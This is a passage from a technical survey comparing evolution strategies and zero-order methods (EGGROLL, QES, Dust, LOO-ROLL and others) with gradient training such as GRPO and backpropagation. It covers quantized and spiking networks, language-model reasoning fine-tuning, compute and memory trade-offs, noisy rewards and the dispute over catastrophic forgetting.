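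Xu and colleagues also prove that the integer weights stay within half a step of the path of unrounded training, but the proof omits the decay factor, which was $\gamma = 0.9$ in the experiments. At that value, a constant update accumulates to at most ten times its size, so an update smaller than 0.05 steps never changes the weight. With $\gamma = 0.58$, the threshold rises to 0.21 steps. This is consistent with one of their tests on the smaller 4-bit model, where recalculating from ten generations gave 13.05% with $\gamma = 0.9$ and only 4.55% with $\gamma = 0.58$.

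One can also avoid the integer problem by keeping the integers fixed. A quantized weight is an integer multiplied by a continuous scale that a group of weights shares. *Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization* introduces QZO, which perturbs only the scales. For 4-bit models, QZO needs less than an eighteenth of the memory of full 16-bit fine-tuning.

*TerMeZO* (2026) fine-tunes language models whose weights take only three values. *Evolutionary fine tuning of quantized convolution-based deep learning models* (2026) mutates random subsets of the weights in an image network, one layer at a time, starting with the layers least sensitive to change.

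### Searching over probabilities

These methods all add noise to a number. For a part that is present or absent, it is more natural to learn the probability $p$ that it is present, as Wang and colleagues did for connections in spiking networks. Their natural-gradient step is proportional to the average of $f(x)(x-p)$, where $x$ is 1 if an offspring has the part and 0 if not.

For example, a gate might open with probability $p = 0.3$ and have a score $f(x)$ of 1 when open ($x = 1$) and 0 when shut ($x = 0$). If the gate is open in three of ten offspring, the average of $f(x)(x-p)$ is $3 \times 0.7/10 = 0.21$, and a learning rate of 0.5 raises $p$ to 0.405.

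The plain gradient with respect to $p$ would divide each term by $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.01$, a single offspring that opened the gate would contribute 100 instead of 0.99. The natural gradient prevents these jumps, but learning becomes very slow when $p$ is near 0 or 1 because almost no offspring sample the less likely value.

All connections in the networks of Wang and colleagues have the same strength, so the finished network needs only one bit for each possible connection. *Signal-Adaptive Trust Regions for Gradient-Free Optimization of Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) builds on their method and turns to the size of the step. A change of 0.01 in $p$ alters the search distribution about 25 times as much at $p = 0.01$ as at $p = 0.5$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The classical remedy is to scale every natural-gradient step so that the divergence stays at a chosen value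 $\delta$:

$$\Delta p = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\; F^{-1} g,$$

where $g$ is the plain gradient and $F$ the Fisher matrix.

The same approach works for a choice among several options. Each offspring gets option $k$ with probability $p_k$, and $x_k$ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. When an offspring scores well, the probability of its option rises and those of the other options fall.

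*Discrete Natural Evolution Strategies* (Amin, 2024) uses a search over discrete choices to fill gaps in a short program. The correct program multiplies its input by 4.2 if the input is above 3.5 and by 2.1 otherwise. The search had to choose the comparison and arithmetic operators, while a Gaussian evolution strategy tuned the numbers. After 10,000 iterations, the program multiplied its input by 3.99 unless the input was below −1.57.

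Amin describes the learned program as functionally similar to the correct one, but the learned program never uses its second branch on the four test inputs. For inputs of 1 and 2, it returns 3.99 and 7.97, while the correct values are 2.1 and 4.2. The best single multiplier for the four examples is 3.97, so the search seems to have fitted a straight line without learning the condition. For comparison, Amin ran an older method, variational optimization, which returned 2.13 and 4.26 on the same inputs but was less stable in training.

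Amin also reports that the Fisher correction made learning worse and concludes that discrete distributions do not need it. The formula in the paper doesn't support this conclusion. It multiplies $x_k - p_k$, the plain gradient when a softmax over adjustable scores produces the probabilities, by $p_k$. For softmax scores, the correct natural gradient is $x_k/p_k$, up to a constant that all options share. If an offspring draws an option with a probability of 0.1, Amin's formula shrinks the step for that option from 0.9 to 0.09, while the natural gradient would enlarge it to 10. The results look like the effect of smaller steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, both versions ended at a loss of 36.9. With 0.001, the loss was 171 with Amin's correction and 134 without it.

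### Gradient training of low-bit models

Quantization-aware training can produce a low-precision model without evolution. It uses straight-through or similar gradients to adjust a continuous copy of every weight. *LC-QAT* (2026) does this for language models with 2 bits per weight. It rounds continuous "proxy" weights to integers, converts the integers to working weights with a linear formula, and replaces the derivative of the rounding step with a smooth estimate.

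Gradient-based methods can also choose among discrete values more directly. *GSQ* (2026) uses the Gumbel-softmax relaxation to assign a low-bit value to each weight, one block of the network at a time. Like a categorical evolution strategy, it adjusts probabilities over discrete options, but it uses backpropagation to compute the updates.

Wu, Lin and Yao (2026) compared both kinds of training on the same 4-bit models in *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space*. Their method, GradCodeS, combines the two. It uses one backward pass to estimate which integer steps should lower the loss, then samples several candidates near that estimate. It measures each candidate's loss and keeps the best one, or keeps the current weights if no candidate improves on them.

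The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and the share of exact answers on MASSIVE, a test of turning spoken-style commands into structured data. L4Q uses straight-through-style gradients, and PV-Tuning alternates between updating the quantized values and the continuous ones.

| Method | Feedback | GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | MASSIVE, Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | – | 27.1 | 25.9 | 0.0 |
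| QES | Scores | 28.8 | 26.4 | 29.3 |
| QuZO | Scores | 29.5 | 26.5 | 31.3 |
| QZO | Scores | 29.8 | 27.6 | 30.1 |
| L4Q | Gradients | 29.9 | 31.1 | 48.3 |
| PV-Tuning | Gradients | 38.7 | 36.9 | 58.7 |
| GradCodeS, all weights | Both | 43.7 | 41.6 | 66.6 |

On GSM8K, the score-based methods barely improved on the untuned models, and the gain from QES on the Llama model was smaller than the variation between runs. On a separate instruction-following test, QES lowered that model's win rate from 46% to 38%. QES also scored slightly below QuZO on all three measures in the table, although it had beaten QuZO on Countdown.

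Much of GradCodeS's advantage comes from the backward pass. Wu and colleagues selected a gradient-guided candidate 68% of the time, compared with 6% for candidates from undirected Gaussian noise. The 6% figure is weak evidence about evolution strategies, which average over many offspring and can improve even when every offspring is worse than the parent.

The test conditions favoured gradient methods because all the models learned from labelled examples, which provide a differentiable loss for every token. Xu and colleagues designed QES for tasks where the only feedback is whether the final answer is correct. Wu and colleagues also developed the winning method, and they gave the methods the same data but did not match the number of candidate evaluations. Even so, straight-through and related gradient methods look like the better choice for supervised fine-tuning when there is enough memory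 for a backward pass.

The main remaining limitation of methods such as LC-QAT is that they need high-precision arithmetic during training. LC-QAT stores continuous proxy weights and multiplies its 2-bit weights by 16-bit floating-point activations. EGG uses the same integer operations for training and inference, so in principle it could be trained on a chip with no floating-point circuits.

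## Data and computing compared with gradient training

Training EGG with its largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as training its transformer baseline, although both models read 16 sequences of text per step. How much this matters depends on which resource is scarce. Data means the game frames, questions or text used in training. Candidate evaluations are the number of times the algorithm scores one setting of the weights on one batch. GPU-hours are the total working time of all the processors, and wall-clock time is how long training takes from start to finish. A thousand GPUs running for an hour use 1,000 GPU-hours but only one hour of wall-clock time. A method can use little of one resource and a lot of another, so a comparison is hard to interpret without knowing which resource was held equal.

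### Atari games and simulated robots

Salimans and colleagues made the first large comparison in 2017. For each of 51 Atari games, they trained their evolution strategy on 1 billion game frames, or about half a year of continuous play. A3C, a policy-gradient method, had used 320 million. Both methods used about the same amount of computation, because the evolution strategy needs less per frame. It has no backward pass and, unlike A3C, does not learn to predict future rewards. The evolution strategy scored higher than A3C on 23 games and lower on 28. It needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C's final performance on most games.

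On the harder simulated robot tasks, the evolution strategy needed up to 10 times as many time steps as TRPO, a policy-gradient method, though it needed fewer on some simple tasks. The evolution strategy's advantage was its speed when run on many processor cores. Teaching a humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on 18 cores and 10 minutes on 1,440, a speedup of about 66 times with 80 times as many cores. The extra data takes only computing time in a simulator, but having to collect ten times as much on a physical robot could make the method impractical.

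These results also depended on the design of the network. An evolution strategy can learn only if some offspring behave differently from others, and on some Atari games the perturbed networks took the same action whatever appeared on the screen. Salimans and colleagues fixed this with virtual batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network using statistics from a fixed set of example frames, so that small differences between images have more effect. On a few robot tasks, they rounded the continuous actions to a small number of discrete values. This non-differentiable step helped training because it made the offspring behave more differently from each other.

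*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) examined how much the 2017 update rule mattered. It compared its own version of the 2017 algorithm with a much simpler evolution strategy from the 1970s, which moves the weights to a weighted average of the best 50 of 798 offspring. Both were tested on eight Atari games, with each run training 1.7 million weights on 400 processors for 10 hours. In 24 comparisons between runs, the simple algorithm did significantly better in 9 and significantly worse in 7. The gradient estimate therefore seems to matter less than having many offspring and evaluating them in parallel.

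Longer training improved the simple algorithm significantly in 16 of the 24 runs, but it did not reliably get either algorithm out of poor strategies. In the submarine game Seaquest, most runs learned to dive to the bottom and shoot from side to side until the oxygen ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues suggest that such strategies are easy to reach and score so much better than random play that it is hard for the search to leave them.

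Sarkar and colleagues later compared EGGROLL with the 2017 algorithm on 16 control tasks and games, tuning each method separately for each task. EGGROLL did better on seven, worse on two and about equally well on seven, often in much less time. This suggests that low-rank noise does little harm on these tasks. Although they report scores relative to PPO, a policy-gradient method, this comparison does not show which tasks favour gradients, because both methods are evolution strategies.

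### Learning from right and wrong answers

The gap between evolution strategies and gradient training is smaller when fine-tuning a language model to reason. The model writes out a solution, and a program checks whether the final answer is correct. The usual gradient method is GRPO, a policy gradient method that samples a group of answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Backpropagation then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely.

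EGGROLL scores offspring in a similar way. If offspring $i$ gets a score of $s_{ij}$ on question $j$, its fitness over $m$ questions is

$$\bar s_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{s_{ij}-\mu_j}{\bar\sigma},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average score of all offspring on that question and $\bar\sigma$ is a single standard deviation for all questions. GRPO's separate standard deviations give extra weight to questions that almost every answer gets right or almost every answer gets wrong. EGGROLL weights all questions equally.

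Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO on RWKV-7 models, using the same hardware and wall-clock time for both. On Countdown, EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy and GRPO 23%, with three seeds each. EGGROLL also did better on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The table shows how many answers each method could generate at once. The last column is calculated by assuming one such batch per update.

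| Task and hardware | Method | Answers in parallel | Updates | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion weights, 1 GPU | EGGROLL | 1,024 | 618 | 633,000 |
| | GRPO | 64 | 915 | 59,000 |
| GSM8K, 7 billion weights, 8 GPUs | EGGROLL | 8,192 | 260 | 2,130,000 |
| | GRPO | 256 | 340 | 87,000 |

On that assumption, EGGROLL generated about 11 times as many answers as GRPO on Countdown and 24 times as many on GSM8K. The comparison therefore shows that EGGROLL made better use of the GPUs in the time available, but not which method learns more from each answer. For puzzles that a program can check instantly, GPU time is the main constraint. If each answer needed a laboratory test or a human judge, the number of answers would matter more, and GRPO might perform better.

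Another group had already obtained a similar result with a much smaller population. According to Sarkar and colleagues, the method in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* outperformed GRPO on Countdown by perturbing all the weights of a language model, with at most around a hundred different perturbations per update. Each offspring generated hundreds of answers, which kept the GPUs busy. According to *DART-ES* (2026), the method saves memory by recreating the noise from seeds, adding it to the existing weights one layer at a time, and removing it afterwards. It also uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so that differences in score come mainly from the weights. GRPO can't use greedy decoding, because every answer in a group would be the same.

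### How much of the lead comes from memory

GRPO generated fewer answers at once largely because backpropagation needs memory to store the activations from the forward pass, a gradient for every weight, and Adam's running averages. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) estimates that training a 30-billion-weight model takes about 600 GB with Adam and 60 GB with a method that only runs the model forwards.

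The choice of model widened the difference. RWKV-7 is a recurrent model with a fixed-size state, so the memory a transformer would use for its KV cache was available for more offspring. When Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen transformers instead, EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO. That is a good result for a method without gradients, but the 12-point lead on Countdown may not be typical.

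"Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale" describes GRPO as infeasible for its largest model, which has 14 billion weights, because of the memory that Adam needs. The model was trained with EGGROLL alone, on 32 GPUs for 12 hours. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME maths competition, from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME, and from 11% to 13% on another competition, HMMT 2025. The AIME gains are large, but without a gradient baseline they don't show which method is better.

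GRPO's infeasibility also seems specific to this setup. At the ratio Chaubard and colleagues give, training 14 billion weights with Adam would take about 280 GB. Standard training software can split that across 32 GPUs, with less than 9 GB on each. Engineers can also apply GRPO to LoRA adapters, small low-rank matrices added to a fixed model, which need far less optimizer memory. Evolution strategies' lower memory use is an advantage, especially on one or two GPUs, but memory limits don't rule out gradient training at this scale.

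An evolution strategy can also optimize some goals that are awkward for GRPO, such as pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. GRPO rewards each attempt separately, while an evolution strategy can give an offspring a single score for all $k$ attempts. Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL can optimize pass@k directly.

### Gains from better use of evaluations

The comparisons with GRPO used antithetic pairs. LOO-ROLL, which evaluates each direction only once, has since improved on EGGROLL. Kaya and Hashemi compared the two methods in 14 post-training settings, giving both the same running time. LOO-ROLL did significantly better in 11 settings, and EGGROLL in none. Nine of the 11 gains remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The table shows the improvement in percentage points on two sets of maths problems.

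| Model size | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 12.2 |
| 8 billion | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| 14 billion | 7.9 | 8.1 |

These gains can't be added to EGGROLL's results against GRPO because the two sets of experiments used different models and settings. Comparing LOO-ROLL directly with a well-tuned GRPO on the same transformer would be more informative.

Experiments on supervised fine-tuning also favour single evaluations. In *AIM-ZO*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that evaluating 16 directions once each gave estimates closer to the true gradient than evaluating 8 directions as pairs. The advantage grew when the noise stayed within a subspace that contained more of the gradient.

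AIM-ZO finds such a subspace by tracking the directions in which each layer's inputs vary most, and it draws its noise from a random selection of them. In tests on one language task, the tracked directions contained 52% to 95% of the gradient's squared length. With equal numbers of forward evaluations, AIM-ZO beat MeZO by an average of 2.85 percentage points over six tasks on a model with 30 billion weights. The theory behind the subspace assumes that the layer has a gradient, so the gain might be smaller in a network with many hard operations.

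### Why the type of feedback matters

An evolution strategy reduces each evaluation to a single number. This is a bigger disadvantage when a gradient method could have learned much more from the same evaluation.

When the only feedback is whether the final answer is correct, gradient methods don't have much more to work with. For an answer with $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the basic policy-gradient estimate is

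$$\hat g = A\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each token and $A$ is the answer's reward relative to the group's average. Backpropagation calculates exactly how to make each token more likely. But the same $A$ multiplies every token, including any wrong turns in an answer that ended up correct. A 500-token solution marked right or wrong provides at most one bit of feedback to either method.

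Salimans and colleagues argue that long tasks can even favour evolution strategies. The sum above has $T$ terms, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to $T$ if the reward doesn't show which actions mattered. An evolution strategy multiplies the score by one noise vector, however long the task is. Its variance does depend on how many weights affect the score, but that number may be fairly small in a model already trained with backpropagation.

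Next-token prediction is very different, because the text itself supplies the correct token at every position. The gradient becomes

$$g = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid y^*_{<t}),$$

where $y^*_t$ is the actual token in the text. A 500-token passage now provides 500 separate corrections. One backward pass, which costs about as much as two forward passes, combines them into a derivative for every weight. For the price of that whole training step, an evolution strategy can score about three offspring, and it learns three numbers.

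The method in Gan's *Iterative RandOpt* combines the two kinds of feedback. It perturbs weights to find good candidates, then trains a single model to imitate their solutions step by step. On GSM8K, four rounds brought a 7-billion-weight model to 92.87%, while an evolution strategy with the same amount of computation levelled off just below 89%. Gan attributes part of the advantage over 0–1 rewards to supervision at every step. The result suggests using weight noise to find good solutions and gradients to learn from them, at least where the model is differentiable.

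### More offspring or more steps

For a fixed amount of computing, evaluating more offspring per step makes each step more accurate but allows fewer steps. Two studies from September 2026 tested this trade-off.

In their fine-tuning study, Chaubard and colleagues trained OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They measured cost in forward passes over groups of 16 examples. The total is

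$$F = s \times a \times 2 \times P,$$

where $s$ is the number of steps, $a$ is the number of groups in a batch and $P$ is the number of antithetic pairs. With 160 pairs and batches of 128 examples, 80 steps took about 205,000 forward passes and reached 94.2% accuracy. MeZO used about 200,000 forward passes for 100,000 steps with one pair each, and reached 91.4%.

The two runs used about the same number of forward passes, but the 80-step run drew only about 10,000 training examples, counting repeats, because all the offspring in a step shared a batch. MeZO drew 1.6 million if it used one batch of 16 examples per step. The offspring in each large step can also run in parallel, so enough GPUs could greatly shorten the 80-step run, while MeZO's 100,000 steps must run one after another.

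The large steps worked because their more accurate estimates allowed a learning rate 500 times as high. Measured by the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, 80 large steps are equivalent to 40,000 of MeZO's. This roughly fits Cho and Han's earlier result that a few large generations can make as much progress as many small ones when the learning rate grows with the number of pairs.

Chaubard and colleagues tried up to 640 pairs of offspring and batches of 1,024, but got the best accuracy with 160 pairs and batches of 128. They suspect that some remaining noise helps the search leave local optima.

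They also introduced a version called 1.5-SPSA, which scores the unperturbed model once per step. For each direction $z_i$, this gives an estimate of how sharply the loss $L$ curves:

$$\hat c_i = \frac{(L_i^{+} - L_0) - (L_0 - L_i^{-})}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $L_0$ is the loss of the unperturbed model, $L_i^{+}$ and $L_i^{-}$ are the losses of the two offspring along that direction, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation size. Directions with strong curvature then get less weight. This version reached 94.5% in 70 steps. The paper gives its lead over backpropagation as 3.1 points in the abstract and 2.5 in the introduction. Either way, a two-way classification task on a pretrained model is an easy case for forward-only training.

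The same researchers found no such benefit from extra offspring when pretraining a small recurrent network. In *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) trained models with 8.44 million weights to predict text one byte at a time, using about 150 GPU-hours for each model.

| Method | Pairs per step | Test loss (nats per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 64 | 2.00 |
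| One network | 256 | 2.11 |
| One network | 1,024 | 2.00 |
| One network, EGGROLL | – | 2.21 |
| Two smaller networks | 64 | 1.76 |

Increasing the number of pairs from 64 to 1,024 reduced the error of the gradient estimate by 94%, but the final loss was the same because the network completed fewer updates. The final loss of 2.11 with 256 pairs probably reflects variation between runs more than the number of pairs. Most of the large runs used a single seed.

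Splitting the model into two networks helped much more. Each trained on its own part of the text with its own loss, and the system averaged their predictions at the end. Noise in one network no longer affected the other's score, so each search covered half as many weights. The smaller networks also ran more efficiently on the GPU, completing 2.2 times as many updates per GPU-hour. After the same number of updates, the two networks still had a lower loss than the single model, at 1.87 against 2.00. However, they can't learn shared features from all the text, and splitting the model further was not always worth the extra computing.

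Chaubard and colleagues express the choice between budgets as a limit on the number of steps. If one step uses $u$ GPU-hours and takes a time $\tau$, a budget of $C$ GPU-hours and a deadline $D$ allow at most

$$s_{\max} = \min\!\left(\frac{C}{u},\ \frac{D}{\tau}\right)$$

steps, rounded down. Their system with 256 networks reached a validation loss of 1.94 in an estimated 16.8 hours, while the version with two networks reached 1.99 in 17.3 hours. The wall-clock times are almost the same, but the larger system used 4,300 GPU-hours and the smaller one 34.6. Someone with idle GPUs and a deadline might accept a 124-fold increase in cost for that improvement. Someone paying by the GPU-hour probably would not.

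### Perturbing activations instead of weights

*Dust* (Dahal, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) tries to close the gap in pretraining by adding noise to a network's activations, the values that pass between its layers, instead of to its weights. Each token gets different noise, so one forward pass can test thousands of perturbations at once, whereas weight perturbation needs a separate version of the weights for each perturbation. The paper therefore calls each token a member of a "virtual population".

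The general technique, node perturbation, relies on the structure of a linear layer. If the layer turns the input $x_t$ at token $t$ into $y_t = Wx_t$, the gradient for its weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_t \delta_t\,x_t^\top, \qquad \delta_t = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_t}.$$

The forward pass gives $x_t$, so the method only has to estimate $\delta_t$. It adds noise $\epsilon_t$ to $y_t$ and multiplies the noise by the resulting change in loss. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it perturbs 4,096 outputs at each token instead of 16.8 million weights.

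The tokens are not fully independent, because attention carries noise from one token to later ones. Noise in one part of the network can also obscure the effect of noise in another. Dust handles these problems by using different token-level rewards for different types of layers and by limiting interference between the parts it perturbs.

Dahal and colleagues estimate that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times more efficient than a transformer version of EGGROLL when training on a million tokens or more. This extrapolated figure is less certain than a measured ratio. They also report that a model with 243 million weights outperformed one 120 times smaller at most population sizes, contrary to the expectation that larger networks always need larger populations. With large populations, Dust performed nearly as well as backpropagation, and better in several settings, but it used substantially more computing.

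The result depends heavily on the optimizer. Q Labs' *Noise* (2026), a public competition from the same group, fixes the model at 37.7 million weights and the training set at 10 million tokens, each used at most once. Dust matched backpropagation when both used plain SGD. With AdamW, a version of Adam common in language-model training, Dust reached a validation loss of 4.167. Backpropagation with Adam did better, reaching 3.769, which corresponds to about a third less perplexity. As with EGG, matching backpropagation under SGD therefore does not mean matching the usual way of training transformers.

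Outside contributors then cut the time needed to reach a loss of 4.2 from 1.76 hours to 1.6 seconds within ten days, a speedup of about 4,000. Other entries lowered the best loss to 3.676, below the Adam baseline. Backpropagation with the same optimizer as the winning entry still did better.

One contributor to these improvements replaced the random noise with a complete set of orthogonal patterns, which measures the effect of every neuron at every token. Another measured credit once at the top of the network and passed it down to all the blocks. Others improved the optimizer, wrote faster GPU code and divided the work among several GPUs. Because some of the speedup came from using more GPUs, GPU-hours may have fallen less than training time. Q Labs cautions that most of the records refine earlier ones and suit this setting, and that larger models will require more fundamental changes.

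### Activation noise and hard operations

The main results for Dust come from ordinary transformers, which backpropagation can already train. In principle, activation noise should also work across a discrete operation, for the same reason that weight noise does. If the noise is large enough to change the operation's output, the loss shows whether the change helped.

The efficiency gain is less certain to carry over. Dust can test thousands of perturbations in one pass because next-token prediction gives a loss at every token. If only the final answer is scored, all the perturbations in that answer share one score, and most of the advantage may disappear. Cache eviction is an intermediate case because each later token has a loss, but the effect of deleting an entry may appear only after hundreds of tokens, mixed with the effects of all the noise added since.

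Some of the fastest entries in the competition may be harder to adapt than Dust. Passing credit from the top of the network down to every block works best when each block changes the signal only slightly. A router or an eviction step can change the signal abruptly, so an estimate made above that step may not apply below it.

Activation noise also can't test the rounding of a weight, because the rounding happens before the layer calculates its output. It can estimate how the loss changes with the rounded weight, but the algorithm must still turn that estimate into an integer step. So a network with 8-bit weights would still need a straight-through estimator or a way to accumulate small changes, like the one in QES.

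## Reliability of training and side effects on the model

People training a model also need to know how often runs fail and what else the training changes, which measures of accuracy and compute use don't show. The most detailed evidence on both comes from fine-tuning ordinary language models with evolution strategies. Backpropagation can train these models, but their reward is usually the share of correct answers, which changes in jumps, like the fitness of a network with discrete operations.

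### Settings that make runs fail

Training with too few offspring can make a model worse. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained three Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with 8 to 64 offspring per update. The table shows the smoothed training reward, where 1 is perfect.

| Model size | Update | 8 offspring | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
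| 0.5 billion | 100 | 0.478 | 0.502 | 0.510 | 0.509 |
| 0.5 billion | 300 | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| 1.5 billion | 300 | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
| 3 billion | 300 | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.903 |

With 8 or 16 offspring, the smallest model lost reward between updates 100 and 300. The larger models did nearly as well with 16 offspring as with 64, and Ba and colleagues conclude that larger models need smaller populations. But the larger models were already much closer to the maximum reward, so population size could make less difference to their results.

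Population size also determines whether normalizing the scores is safe. Ba and colleagues got higher rewards with normalized scores than with raw ones, but Cho and Han found that normalization caused runs with two antithetic pairs to collapse. The stronger models in those runs improved briefly before collapsing, so the problem might not have shown up in a short trial. Even with raw scores, the smallest model made no progress on GSM8K.

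The perturbation size, σ, can also cause failures. Ba and colleagues warn that a very small σ can trap the search near a local optimum and a very large one can make performance collapse. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tried σ at 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0015 on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights and chose the largest. They always set the learning rate to half of σ, so their sweep doesn't separate the effects of the two.

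Settings that suit one model can also fail on another. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolution settings for two models and four tasks. In seven of the eight combinations, the evolution strategy's accuracy was within about 4 percentage points of GRPO's. In the eighth, Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown, the evolution strategy reached 15.2% and GRPO 37.6%.

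Abdi and colleagues got better results on some tasks by storing weights in fp16 instead of bf16, another 16-bit number format. Just below 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to a weight of that size usually leaves it unchanged after rounding. Neighbouring fp16 numbers are eight times closer together, which may explain the improvement.

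Results varied less across random seeds here than in the small spiking networks, where an unlucky seed could lower the score by 10 to 20 points. Hoy and colleagues trained on four tasks in sequence with three seeds. Accuracy on the task just trained had a standard deviation of at most 1.0 points with the evolution strategy, compared with 1.3 to 7.3 points with GRPO. Part of GRPO's spread must come from the evaluation, because the untrained model's maths score already varied by 4.0 points in those runs.

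### Noisy scores

Dailey and colleagues measured a model's accuracy at closely spaced points along a random line through its weight space. The model always picked its most probable token, so repeating a measurement gave the same result. Yet accuracy jumped up and down over distances much shorter than a normal perturbation. For an evolution strategy, these jumps act like random error in the score.

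They model the reward as a slope plus downward curvature plus jitter. The expected improvement from one update with normalized scores is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta R] \approx \frac{\alpha\,\lVert g\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^2) + \sigma_\xi^2/\sigma^2}} \;-\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}(Q),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $g$ the gradient, $Q$ the curvature matrix, $\sigma_\xi$ the standard deviation of the jitter and $N$ the number of offspring. A small σ makes the jitter term large, and a large σ makes the curvature term large. The best value lies between them:

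$$\sigma_* = \left(\frac{2\sigma_\xi^2}{\mathrm{tr}(Q^2)}\right)^{1/4}.$$

If the jitter averages out over questions, scoring each offspring on sixteen times as many questions halves the best σ. Accuracy on Sudoku after 300 updates was highest at an intermediate σ, as the model predicts.

The last term of the improvement formula is the harm from random sideways movement, which shrinks as the population grows. Once this harm is small, adding offspring helps little. Dailey and colleagues confirmed this by drawing 30 separate updates at each population size from saved Sudoku models. The average improvement levelled off at about 30 offspring, although larger populations continued to make the updates shorter.

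Sampling the answers adds more noise, because changing one early token can alter the rest of a solution. Subtracting one score in an antithetic pair from the other reduces the variance only if the two scores rise and fall together closely enough, which for equal variances means a correlation above 0.5. Ba and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.13 on GSM8K at σ = 0.001, even when both offspring used the same random seed to generate answers. The correlation was 0.55 at σ = 0.0001, and 0.92 for a film-review task that scored fixed text instead of new answers. In a full GSM8K run, pairs had no advantage over single evaluations, which is consistent with the gains from LOO-ROLL.

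### Lucky offspring and flawed rewards

Noise is most harmful when an algorithm keeps only the offspring with the highest score. If 30 offspring each have a true accuracy of 50% and are tested on 200 questions, each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. With independent errors, the top scorer will appear about 7 points better than it is. Testing all offspring on the same questions reduces the error, since they all get the same difficult ones. A weighted average over the population also reduces the effect of one offspring's luck, which may partly explain why it beat moving towards the best of 30 in the experiments by Dailey and colleagues.

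Luck can also affect results when researchers choose which version of a model to report. Abdi and colleagues give the peak validation accuracy of each run, which tends to overstate accuracy for both evolution and GRPO.

Averaging cannot correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. In the maths runs by Ba and colleagues, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer in the required format earned 0.1, and an answer in the wrong format earned nothing. A model can therefore raise its reward considerably by learning the required format. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured this effect for a method that selects randomly perturbed models. On GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from answers that were already right but badly formatted, and 12.3 came from questions the original model had got wrong. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

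In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuning raised a 3-billion-weight model's score on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5%, and a 14-billion-weight model's score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, from 0.2% to 29.5%. These gains need careful interpretation because both models started with very low scores, and some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format.

### The dispute over forgetting

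In January 2026, Abdi and colleagues reported catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities while a network learns a new task. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown puzzles with 30 offspring per update, σ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.0005. They tracked the model's earlier abilities with HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue.

A model trained on Countdown puzzles with an evolution strategy had nearly reached its maximum accuracy on them after about 200 updates. Its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best value. A model trained with GRPO on the same puzzles stayed stable. After 500 updates, the evolved model had moved about 1,000 times as far from its original weights as the GRPO model. GRPO left about 95% of the weights almost unchanged, whereas the evolution strategy changed most of them. Abdi and colleagues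 attribute the forgetting to these large, dense changes, but they tested only one earlier ability and one model.

In August 2026, Ba and colleagues disputed this explanation. Their evolved models also moved 41 to 44 times as far as the GRPO models, but mostly kept their other abilities. The table shows average changes, in percentage points, on five tests outside the GSM8K training task. "Best of 32" counts a question as solved if any of 32 attempts is correct.

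| Model | Evolution, one attempt | GRPO, one attempt | Evolution, best of 32 | GRPO, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.4 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

GRPO improved single attempts but had the side effect of making the answers less varied, so 32 attempts solved slightly fewer questions than before. Some losses also don't show in the averages. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the smallest model's score fell from 27.6% to 24.9% with evolution and to 25.0% with GRPO.

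### Does only a small part of the change matter?

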